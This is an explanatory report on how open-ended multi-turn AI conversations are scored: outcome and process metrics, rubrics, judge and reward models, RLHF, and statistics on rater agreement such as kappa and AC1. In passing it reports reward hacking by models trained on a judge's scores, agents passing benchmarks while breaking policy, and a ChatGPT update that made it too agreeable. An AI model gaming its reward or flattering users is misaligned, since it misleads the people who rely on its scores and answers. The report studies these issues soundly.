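# Scoring open-ended multi-turn conversations when people disagree about success

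## What does it mean for an open-ended conversation to succeed?

Scoring a conversation means giving it a number or a verdict, so that people can compare two speakers, train one of them, or decide whether a service works. Supervisors have long scored conversations by therapists, tutors and call-centre staff. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this on a much larger scale because they use the scores to compare and train their models.

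Open-ended conversations, such as coaching, emotional support, tutoring and advice about a hard decision, have no agreed definition of a good ending, and careful people who read the same transcript often disagree about whether it went well. Such conversations are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations with Claude, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. About a quarter of those conversations were about work. Anthropic lists what good guidance is and how to measure it as open questions.

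### Booking a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on customer requests such as changing an airline reservation. One language model plays the customer, and the model under test plays the airline's agent. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and can look up and change records in a mock database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent passes if both checks succeed, so nobody has to read the transcript to score it.

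The hard part is writing each task so that only one end state can be correct. If the instructions for the simulated customer leave out a preferred payment method, the customer may name different cards on different runs, and the correct database changes with them. Yao and colleagues therefore tested their draft instructions in trial runs and rewrote them repeatedly to remove ambiguities. Even then, an agent can pass despite breaking the policy. If it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm, the final database is the same as if it had asked. Researchers still find the method worthwhile. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses exact match to mark 200 airline conversations from a successor to this benchmark as pass or fail.

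End-state scoring also has a more attractive property: the route doesn't matter. An agent can ask its questions in any order and still arrive at the right booking. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) keeps this property without the database. One language model infers the end state from the record of the conversation, and another compares it with the end state specified by the scenario's designers. The verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. But the method still requires someone to write down the correct end state before the conversation begins.

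Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that researchers can test goal-oriented dialogue by task completion but have no agreed standard method for evaluating conversation without a precise goal.

### Leaving a job

Suppose a person asks an assistant, "Should I leave my job?" The assistant takes six turns (a turn is one message by one speaker) and asks an open question in each, such as what a good week at work looks like, what the person would miss, or how long their savings would last. It makes no recommendation. Afterwards the person gives the conversation 3 out of 5. Three outside raters, who only read the transcript, disagree. The first approves because the assistant left the decision to the person whose life it affects. The second also approves, but finds one or two of the otherwise good questions repetitive. The third marks the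 conversation as a failure because the person asked a question and never got an answer. Six months later, the person is content.

OpenAI has chosen similar restraint for ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through with questions and pros and cons rather than give an answer. Some evidence also supports the dissenting rater. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one that put its questions in one column and its answers, always visible, in another. Participants preferred the two-column version. Health questions differ from career decisions, but the result suggests that an assistant can ask questions without withholding answers.

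Here is the job conversation under several scores, each of a kind that researchers actually use.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome metric | Whether the person is content six months later | Success |
| Process metric: open questions | Share of the assistant's turns that ask an open question | 6 out of 6, the maximum |
| Process metric: advice density | Suggestions for action, relative to length | 0, the minimum |
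| Participant rating | The person's own verdict | 3 out of 5 |
| Outside raters | Verdicts of three readers | 2 for, 1 against |

An outcome metric is a score based on what happened after the conversation or because of it. Anyone who credits the assistant with a person's later happiness assumes that the conversation caused it. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) shows why that assumption can be unsafe. Levitt invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin on a website. "Should I quit my job?" was the most popular of the important questions, with 2,186 tosses. People who went on to make an important change reported being about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who didn't. The two groups also differed in age, income and much else, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the change made people happier. The random toss let Levitt get around this problem. On important questions, people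 whose coin came up for change were somewhat more likely to make it, and on average they were happier six months later. The participants were volunteers, and Levitt collected only 8,159 six-month surveys from 22,511 tosses. An outcome metric would therefore give a good score to a coin toss that came up for change, even though it involved no conversational skill.

The usual remedy is a comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advised group said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Without the control group, the researchers could not have separated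 the effect of the advice from the effect of a friendly chat.

Process metrics cover only what the speakers did, so they don't require waiting for an outcome or working out whether the conversation caused it. The open-question share, the fraction of a clinician's turns that invite a broad answer, comes from *MedConceal* (2026), a test of how well models draw out patients' hidden worries. Advice density comes from Luettgau and colleagues, who used it to check that their chatbot gave advice when instructed to. Neither group offered its count as a complete measure of quality. Using a count that way assumes that the counted behaviour is what makes a conversation good. The table shows that the choice of count matters, since two reasonable counts put the same six turns at opposite ends of the scale.

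Using process scores also assumes, less obviously, that they contain information the outcome doesn't. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tests whether a software agent's process score still predicts anything useful once the evaluator knows how the task ended and what it cost. The result depended heavily on which language model did the scoring. In both models tested this way, information about the ending shifted the process score more than evidence about the process did. Knowing the ending may well sway human readers too. Six questions in a row probably look wiser to someone who already knows that the person ended up content.

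The remaining measure is rater judgement, a person's overall verdict. Using it means assuming that people can recognise a good conversation and that their verdicts refer to the same thing. The participant knows what the job is like but may be rating their mood at the end. Outside raters have only the transcript, and Smith and colleagues point out that it may be harder to judge a conversation one wasn't part of. They also cite psychological research on the recency effect, the extra weight people give to whatever came last, which in this case was yet another question. After having to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, OpenAI drew a related distinction between whether someone liked an answer in the moment and whether it proved useful over time.

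### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes a score's reliability from its validity. Reliability is how consistent the score is when the measurement is repeated with other raters or other conversations. Validity is how well the score measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

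A score can be reliable without being valid. A program that counts question marks will give the job conversation the same number every time, whether or not the questions helped. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in seven language models that graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims. When an edit changed only the wording, the models kept the same verdict about 94% of the time, so they would have scored very well on a test of consistency alone. But when an edit changed what was being claimed and the verdict should have changed, it did so only about 32% of the time.

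*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a language model to read a whole conversation and decide whether a named behaviour occurs in it. Three repeat runs all gave the same verdict on 82.5% of the sampled conversations. This is decent evidence that the verdicts are reliable, but not that they are correct, because the model could make the same mistake in every run.

A person's contentment six months after a conversation is arguably close to what they wanted from it, so it has a good claim to validity as a target. But it is an unreliable measurement, because a bad week or a new manager could have changed the answer. Averaged over thousands of people, with a comparison group, such scores may be informative, but one score is very weak evidence about one conversation. Whether to call the measure "valid" depends partly on definitions. Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability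 Without "Reliability"?*, argues that validity can exist without reliability if "reliability" means only that raters' scores correlate, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion. Under the second definition, one person's contentment can't support a verdict on one assistant.

### From scores to training

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of assistants that use software tools, gives correctness a weight of 0.30, consistency, relevance and efficiency 0.20 each, and adaptability to the user's corrections 0.10. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians to write rubrics for complex health conversations. The weights matter as much as the criteria. A career-advice rubric might give 0.5 for open questions, 0.3 for drawing out both sides and 0.2 for a clear recommendation. If the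 job conversation fully meets the first two criteria but makes no recommendation, it earns 0.8. Swapping the weights for open questions and a clear recommendation would lower its score to 0.5.

A judge model is a language model that evaluates conversations in place of people. It receives a transcript and instructions, sometimes with a rubric or a model answer, and returns a score, a choice between two conversations, or a written explanation. Judge models are cheap and quick, but their accuracy varies with the question. Chuang and colleagues found agreement of over 90% with a judge that was given the expected ending. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared judge models with people on 50 samples of everyday dialogue. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, matched people's ratings less closely on the softer qualities, with correlations of only 0.34 for the intention behind a reply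 and 0.35 for its style, compared with over 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. These correlations can't be compared directly with the agreement rate that Chuang and colleagues found.

A reward model learns from human judgements to predict them, and gives its prediction as a single number. Typically, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Training adjusts the model until the replies people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. After many thousands of such choices, it can score replies that no person has read. Unlike a judge model, which works from written instructions, a reward model learns from examples, so its scores reflect whatever its raters happened to favour, including preferences that nobody would have written into a rubric.

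Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those numbers to change a model's behaviour. The developer starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation, collects people's choices between its replies, and trains a reward model on those choices. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This cycle repeats many times. In newer variants, a judge model supplies some of the feedback. For example, to make Claude less prone to flattery, Anthropic had it write two replies to each of many invented relationship problems, while a separate copy graded how well the replies fitted the company's written principles.

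Errors in the score therefore affect any model trained on it. Suppose another assistant had told the person "Yes, quit", and the person, delighted, had given it 5 out of 5. If ratings like this are the training signal, the next model will ask fewer questions and say "quit" more often. In the more extreme case, called reward hacking, a model finds a way to raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports examples of this in models trained on a judge's scores.

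### Three difficulties

The job conversation is hard to score, and a better scoring form or a more careful rater would only partly solve the problem. One reason is that outcomes are noisy. Six months later, the person may have had a pay rise, a new manager or a new baby, and the conversation was at most one of many influences.

Raters also disagree. Some of the disagreement is label noise, meaning slips and chance variation that would average out with more raters. The split over the missing recommendation looks more like genuine disagreement. One reader thinks an adviser should leave the decision to the person being advised, another thinks an adviser should recommend an option, and neither has misread the conversation. Adding raters would show more precisely how opinion divides, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

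Skilled people also succeed in different ways. Another good adviser might have said in the second turn that the person should stay until they had an offer in hand, then spent the rest of the conversation on how to get one. That might have served the person just as well, but it would have failed any rubric built around open questions. A flight benchmark can accept any approach that reaches the right result because it checks only the result. After the job conversation, nobody can confidently attribute the outcome to the assistant, so the scorer has to examine the conversation itself and decide which approaches count as good.

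## How much do raters agree, and how is agreement measured?

Three readers of the job conversation split two to one. To find out how common such splits are, researchers ask several people to label the same batch of conversations and calculate how often the labels match. Different formulas for this can give very different results. One set of labels discussed below scores 0.86, 0.22 or 0.83, depending on the formula.

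### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Two raters who match on 86 of 100 replies have a raw agreement of 0.86. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) calls raw agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overestimate reliability, because raters also match by chance.

Much of the agreement between raters can be due to chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of replies acceptable at random, without reading them. Both will say "acceptable" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "not acceptable" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on about 82% of replies. If each labeled half of the replies acceptable, they would agree on only about 50%.

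Raw percent agreement is hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of items that get a particular label. In *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), two researchers used a checklist to mark which pieces of information the user had received in each of 50 chatbot conversations. They agreed on 78% of the checklist items. That is decent if users had received about half of the items, but worse than random guessing at that rate if they had received 90%.

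### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that luck would produce. Cohen's kappa, the best-known one for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. If one rater calls a share *a* of the replies acceptable and the other calls a share *b* acceptable, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), the same calculation used above for the people who didn't read anything. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 against a 5 on a five-point scale.

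Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each conversation, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. The three raters of the job conversation form three pairs, and only the two who approved agree, so that conversation scores one third. The formula averages these shares over all conversations and estimates chance agreement from how often all the raters together used each label.

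Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Its main advantages are that it handles missing labels, which are common when each rater sees only some of the conversations, and that it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. When labels are yes-or-no and none are missing, its value is usually very close to that of Fleiss' kappa.

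### The prevalence paradox

Suppose two raters mark 100 chatbot replies. They both call 83 acceptable and 3 not acceptable, and they disagree on the other 14, with each rater stricter on 7. Each has therefore called 90 replies acceptable, so chance agreement is 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Now suppose the same raters mark 100 replies from a more mixed batch. They disagree on 14 in the same way, but the other 86 divide evenly between acceptable and not acceptable. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.72.

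| | Mostly acceptable replies | Half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say acceptable | 83 | 43 |
| Both raters say not acceptable | 3 | 43 |
| Raters split | 14 | 14 |
| Raw agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement used in kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.22** | **0.72** |
| Chance agreement used in AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | **0.83** | **0.72** |

When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always agree. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence for raters of fixed accuracy, and the effect becomes noticeable once the more common label passes about 60%.

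In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people scored multi-turn medical conversations. On one measure of quality, 97.05% of their scores were identical, yet kappa was −0.01. To see how this can happen, suppose two raters both pass 97 of 100 conversations, one faults two of the remaining three, and the other faults only the third. They agree on 97% of the conversations but never fault the same one. The agreement expected by chance is slightly above 97%, so kappa is about −0.01.

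Gwet's AC1 keeps the formula for kappa but estimates chance agreement differently:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the average share of replies that the two raters call acceptable. Chance agreement in AC1 peaks at 0.5 when the two labels are equally common and falls towards zero as one label becomes dominant, whereas in kappa it rises towards 1. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. In the first batch of replies, *q* is 0.9, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.83.

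*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) summarises an ongoing debate about whether AC1 is a better formula than kappa. One group of statisticians found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and recommends it when samples are small and labels are skewed. Vach and Gerke object that AC1 rests on a different model of chance, so it measures something different and can't simply replace kappa. A third option fixes chance agreement at one half for yes-or-no labels, which gives 0.72 for both batches above.

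The objection has merit because the low kappa in the first batch reflects real disagreement about which replies to reject. Each rater rejected 10 replies, but they agreed on only 3, so if one rater rejects a reply, the chance that the other does too is just 30%. Someone who wants raters to catch bad replies should worry about that, and they wouldn't see the problem from an AC1 of 0.83. But for someone who wants to know how often a second rater would change a typical label, the raw agreement of 0.86 is more useful.

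When one label is rare, a few items can also change kappa a lot. If the raters had both rejected 4 of the 14 replies they split on (two accepted by each rater), kappa would have been 0.53 instead of 0.22, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.83 to 0.87. A confidence interval is therefore more informative than a second decimal place.

### Three clinicians and 2,908 judgements

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed agreement figures for hard conversations. The benchmark tests how language models respond to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis. It has 718 simulated conversations, of which 299 have a single user message and nearly all the rest have three. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages, and the model under test writes all the replies.

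Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 criteria. A language model drafted most of the rubrics from a clinician's notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many more. Each criterion names one behaviour, such as giving a crisis line's number, and has a weight from 1 to 20. The tested model's final reply either meets a criterion or doesn't, and the model's score for the conversation is the share of the total weight that this reply earns. Earlier replies serve only as context.

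A panel of three judge models does the scoring. To check it, Rein and colleagues took 75 of the conversations and had four language models reply to each. Three licensed clinicians then independently marked the final replies on each criterion, and 2,908 judgements had a verdict from all three. The clinicians were unanimous on 75% of these. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average raw agreement between two clinicians was about 83%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.64.

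The criteria fall into seven groups, which Rein and colleagues call dimensions. In the table, the base rate is the share of criteria that the clinicians judged to be met.

| Dimension | Base rate | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable resources (suitable crisis services) | 0.64 | 0.895 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| De-escalation (steps that reduce distress) | 0.45 | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.623 |
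| Compassionate engagement | 0.75 | 0.797 | 0.457 | 0.675 |
| Harmless response | 0.85 | 0.844 | 0.387 | 0.791 |
| Identification (recognising the distress) | 0.75 | 0.751 | 0.332 | 0.604 |
| Disclaimers (not a substitute for a clinician) | 0.05 | 0.928 | 0.274 | 0.920 |
| Moralization (avoiding shaming or lecturing) | 0.90 | 0.859 | 0.206 | 0.828 |
| All judgements pooled | | 0.834 | 0.640 | 0.690 |

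The moralization row nearly matches the worked example, with a base rate of 0.90, raw agreement of 0.86, kappa of 0.21 and AC1 of 0.83. Moralization and disclaimers rank lowest by kappa but highest by AC1. Rein and colleagues describe them as the two dimensions on which clinicians agree most. This is slightly inaccurate, because raw agreement was higher on actionable resources than on moralization, but both dimensions were above the pooled figure.

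They attribute the low kappas on these two dimensions to the paradox and call AC1 the more faithful summary there. AC1 does describe agreement on typical verdicts fairly, but it overstates agreement on the rare ones. The figures imply that when one clinician thought a reply moralised, another agreed only about three times in ten. Similarly, when one clinician found a disclaimer, another usually didn't. The clinicians' near-unanimity on these dimensions comes mostly from replies without moralising or disclaimers.

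Identification has the lowest raw agreement and the lowest AC1 of any dimension, and its base rate of 0.75 is too moderate to explain the low agreement. The clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the person's distress or can show understanding by responding suitably. De-escalation is the easiest result to interpret because its labels are close to evenly divided, which makes kappa and AC1 nearly equal.

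The pooled kappa of 0.64 also needs careful interpretation, because the seven separate kappas average only 0.434. Pooling raises the figure because the dimensions have such different base rates. Across all the judgements together, the share of criteria met is fairly moderate, so chance agreement is roughly 0.54, compared with 0.82 for moralization alone. Pooled kappa therefore counts the clinicians' agreement that replies rarely contain disclaimers or moralise as better than chance, even though anyone could predict it from the base rates. AC1 falls with pooling, from an average of about 0.75 over the dimensions to 0.69. Rein and colleagues report both kappas and call the lower one more conservative.

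### The failed per-turn labels

The same clinicians also rated 492 individual assistant turns from these conversations. They marked each turn as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and said whether they would send it. Agreement was much lower here, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for willingness to send. Rein and colleagues had hoped to use the labels to measure whether models get worse as a conversation goes on, but withdrew that analysis.

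The prevalence paradox may explain part of the collapse. Rein and colleagues report neither base rates nor raw agreement for these labels, and a kappa of 0.05 is compatible with very different levels of raw agreement. If the clinicians would have sent about half of the turns, they agreed on roughly 52% of all turns, barely better than tossing coins. If they would have sent 95%, they agreed on about 91%.

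Even in the milder case, the labels would have been no use for studying where conversations go wrong, which depends on the "don't send" verdicts. With 95% of turns judged fit to send and a kappa of 0.05, a second clinician would agree with a "don't send" verdict only about one time in ten. Withdrawing the analysis was therefore the right decision under either reading.

However, the drop from 0.64 to 0.03 overstates how much worse the clinicians did, because pooling raised the 0.64 figure, as just described. The average of 0.43 is a fairer comparison, and the figure for moralization was only 0.21. The tasks also differed, since raters used each rubric criterion to judge whether a reply did one particular thing, but gave an overall verdict on safety on the per-turn form. So the failure can't be attributed to the move from final replies to individual turns. Rein and colleagues plan to give future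 raters worked examples of each label and a procedure for settling disagreements.

### Natural turns and preferred replies

Skewed labels don't always explain a low agreement coefficient, though they are easy to blame. Besides the checklist exercise, Zheng and colleagues tested whether their simulated users sounded natural. They recruited 38 people online, gave each of them 11 to 13 conversations, and had three people rate each of 421 user turns on a four-point scale. After the scale was collapsed to natural or unnatural, a majority of raters called 82.1% of the turns natural. All three raters called a turn unnatural in only 2.6% of cases. Yet Krippendorff's alpha was 0.069.

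The published numbers imply that two raters of the same turn agreed only about 65% of the time, when chance alone would give about 62%. This low raw agreement suggests that the result is not another case of the paradox, even though 82% of turns fall on one side. All three raters called a turn natural in fewer than half of the cases. The 82.1% figure hides this because it counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one.

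Zheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to small differences in degree, since only 14.2% of the disputed cases involved the extreme labels "completely natural" and "not at all natural". That's plausible for many of the turns, but the raters differed widely. One called just 11.9% of turns natural, and at least one other called every turn natural. The result supports the modest conclusion that most raters found most of the turns passable, but it is almost no help in deciding which turns were unnatural.

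Raters can disagree just as much when they choose between replies. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people picked the better of two replies in emotional conversations. Pairs of raters made the same choice 57.6% of the time on average. Kappa for the three pairs was 0.21, 0.23 and −0.02. Chance agreement was close to one half for each pair, so skewed labels can't account for the low values. The raters also tagged the emotions in the conversations, and on average only 22.5% of the tags used by either member of a pair were used by both.

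### One turn or several

All of this suggests that raters should agree less on longer conversations, which give them more to notice and weigh. Direct comparisons are scarce, but *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), a study of how to make a language model more empathetic, includes one. Raters scored 88 single-turn and 112 multi-turn items on ten questions, using a five-point scale, after practising on 75 other items and discussing their disagreements.

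Cohen's kappa for the two main raters was lower in the multi-turn set than in the single-turn set on every question. The average was 0.764 for single-turn items and 0.644 for multi-turn items, excluding the question of whether the reply contradicted itself, which had poor agreement in both sets. Agreement fell most on whether the reply fulfilled the user's request, from 0.895 to 0.699. Agreement on whether the emotional tone fitted the situation fell from 0.813 to 0.680. Agreement on repetition fell less, from 0.700 to 0.636.

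Chebrolu and colleagues suggest that raters of longer conversations base their judgements on different turns. That fits the drop in agreement on whether a request was fulfilled, since a user may make several requests or change one. But the evidence comes from one pair of raters, and the two sets contained different items. If scores in the multi-turn set were clustered more tightly around a few values, that alone could have lowered kappa. The drop is more convincing because it appeared on all ten questions, but the questions aren't independent, since the same two people answered all of them about the same items.

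A kappa of 0.644 is almost the same as the pooled figure from *DistressBench* and much higher than the coefficients for naturalness or preferred replies. Raters seem to agree less when conversations have more turns, but question wording and rater training may matter more.

### When the question has a checkable answer

Raters can agree very closely even on multi-turn conversations if they are checking a fact. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of how medical chatbots handle interruptions, two people read 60 dialogues and recorded whether the chatbot had asked a set question about eye redness. They agreed on all 60, for a kappa of 1. In a second task, the raters checked whether the chatbot had conveyed a set list of points. They agreed on 55 of 60 dialogues, for a kappa of 0.831 (95% confidence interval 0.667 to 0.966). The five disagreements were mainly judgement calls about how strictly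 to apply one of the points, the advice on when to seek further help.

People still agree on the broader question of whether a customer achieved a goal, provided someone has written the goal down in advance. Chuang and colleagues, whose method compares the end of a conversation with a specified end state, had two experts and a judge model assess goal completion in 50 conversations. All three agreed on 82.7% of them. In a separate check, three people decided whether the system had correctly inferred the state of the customer's account after a given step. The majority said yes 92% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.86. Labels this skewed can produce a low kappa despite high agreement, but here kappa stayed high because the raters also agreed on the few failures.

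Raters agree less when users haven't stated a goal. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers answered nearly the same question as the one about customers' goals, labelling up to 300 real chatbot conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of their disagreements involved conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the assistant asks how it can help. One researcher tended to call these completed and the other didn't.

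*ToolTurns* shows a similar contrast in how well a person and a judge model agree. Kappa was 0.68 for whether the assistant completed its task, and weighted kappa was 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality. Scoring an open-ended conversation is usually more like rating dialogue quality, the harder case.

### Reading a low coefficient

Papers often translate coefficients into words using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. A kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. James reports further criticism that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

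Applying the bands to AC1 is more problematic. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate because AC1 and kappa aren't comparable. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies them to clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder, where one pair of raters scored 0.565 on kappa ("moderate") and 0.757 on AC1 ("substantial"). A second pair scored 0.600 on kappa and 0.840 on AC1, while a third scored 0.737 and 0.820, so the third pair's agreement was higher than the second's on kappa but lower on AC1.

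It's better to start with raw agreement and base rates. If kappa is low but raw agreement is high and one label dominates, the raters may agree well on ordinary conversations but poorly on rare ones. If raw agreement is also close to chance, as it was for naturalness and for the choices in *AttuneBench*, one rater's label poorly predicts another's. Researchers then can't treat one person's verdict as a fact about the conversation, whichever coefficient they use.

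A low agreement coefficient can result from careless raters, a vague question, or careful raters with different standards. The formulas use only the labels, which can look the same in all three cases, so the coefficient doesn't identify the cause.

Averaged ratings can still be useful when the agreement coefficient is low. James points to work on measuring the reliability of a group's combined rating separately from a single rater's. In Chebrolu and colleagues' study, for example, the question about contradictions had a kappa of 0.395 for single-turn items and 0.342 for multi-turn items, but the reliability of its averaged ratings was 0.74.

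The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, roughly estimates how many raters a study needs. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If we treat the coefficients above as estimates of *r*, the average rating of three clinicians with a kappa of 0.64 would have a reliability of about 0.84. At the naturalness study's alpha of 0.069, a reliability of 0.80 would require more than 50 raters per turn. Even then, as with the job conversation, the extra raters would only measure how opinion is split, not resolve the disagreement.

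## Why do people disagree about the same conversation?

One of the three readers of the job conversation marked it as a failure. If the form had not recorded the reader's reason, at least five explanations would fit the mark.

| Source of disagreement | How it could produce the failing mark | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The reader skimmed the transcript and ticked the wrong box | Check reading times, or have the reader look again |
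| Underspecified question | The form asked if the conversation "worked", and the reader took that to mean "was the question answered?" | Define the term and collect new labels |
| Different reading of the situation | The reader thought the person had already decided to quit and wanted support | Ask each reader what the person wanted, or supply the missing facts |
| Different standards | The reader thinks an adviser should recommend something | Ask for reasons, and look for the same pattern across many conversations |
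| No settled preference | The reader had no real view and might have passed the conversation on another day | Have the same reader rate it again weeks later |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, sorts the causes more coarsely, into the text, the task and the rater. The finer division is useful here because each source needs a different remedy. For example, replacing a rater makes sense if they were careless, but only hides the disagreement if they hold a minority view.

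### Carelessness

Careless raters give labels that differ from the ones they would give after reading properly. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the safety of the same 350 short conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. To find careless labels, they counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

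Roughly one rater in seven was unreliable, but the remaining 104 still disagreed widely. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. Their screen for unreliable raters would also miss someone who reads at a normal speed but overlooks a crucial line.

Asking raters to explain and review their labels catches more of these mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a simpler task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled 500 items and explained each label, then reviewed their own explanations and one another's. The number of items with more than one label fell after the raters reviewed their own work, and fell again after they reviewed their colleagues'. Some apparent differences of opinion were therefore mistakes, although a reviewer can also reject an unusual but defensible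 reading.

Carelessness explains less of the disagreement in other data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied social media posts that raters had labelled hateful, offensive or normal, highlighting the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still gave different labels. Raters who had only skimmed the posts would be unlikely to overlap this much. The same check would work for conversations if raters marked the turns that decided their verdict.

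### An underspecified question

The clinicians in *DistressBench* agreed least on whether a reply identified the user's distress. Rein and colleagues tested two explanations, and the results supported neither. The first was that some users only hinted at their distress, but agreement was slightly higher for those users (79.3%) than for users who stated it openly (74.0%). The second was that the criteria were vague, but agreement on the more specific criteria, which quoted the user's own words, was about the same (75.1%) as on the others (75.2%).

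The remaining explanation is the split over whether a reply must name the distress or can just act on it. The guidelines didn't settle this for criteria such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". Results on the other dimensions fit this explanation. Raw agreement was lowest on the three dimensions about whether a reply did something adequately, and highest on the two about whether it contains particular content, such as a crisis line.

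Rein and colleagues call this a gap in their instructions rather than unavoidable subjectivity in clinical judgment, and say they would fix it first. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out alternatives. Telling clinicians which replies count and then collecting new labels would test it directly.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found almost the same split and drew the opposite conclusion. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, after a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising together. One of the eight scales covered how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy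 and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that the more lenient one rated 4. Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve.

Both teams may be partly right. A written rule that the reply must say "I am an AI" would probably make the labels agree, because anyone can check for it. But the lenient psychiatrist would then be marking replies down for an omission they consider harmless. Clearer instructions can thus make labels agree while raters still disagree about quality. Researchers can check for this by asking raters whether they endorse the new rule. Those who object hold a different standard, while those who don't mind which rule applies only needed an instruction.

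### Different readings of the situation

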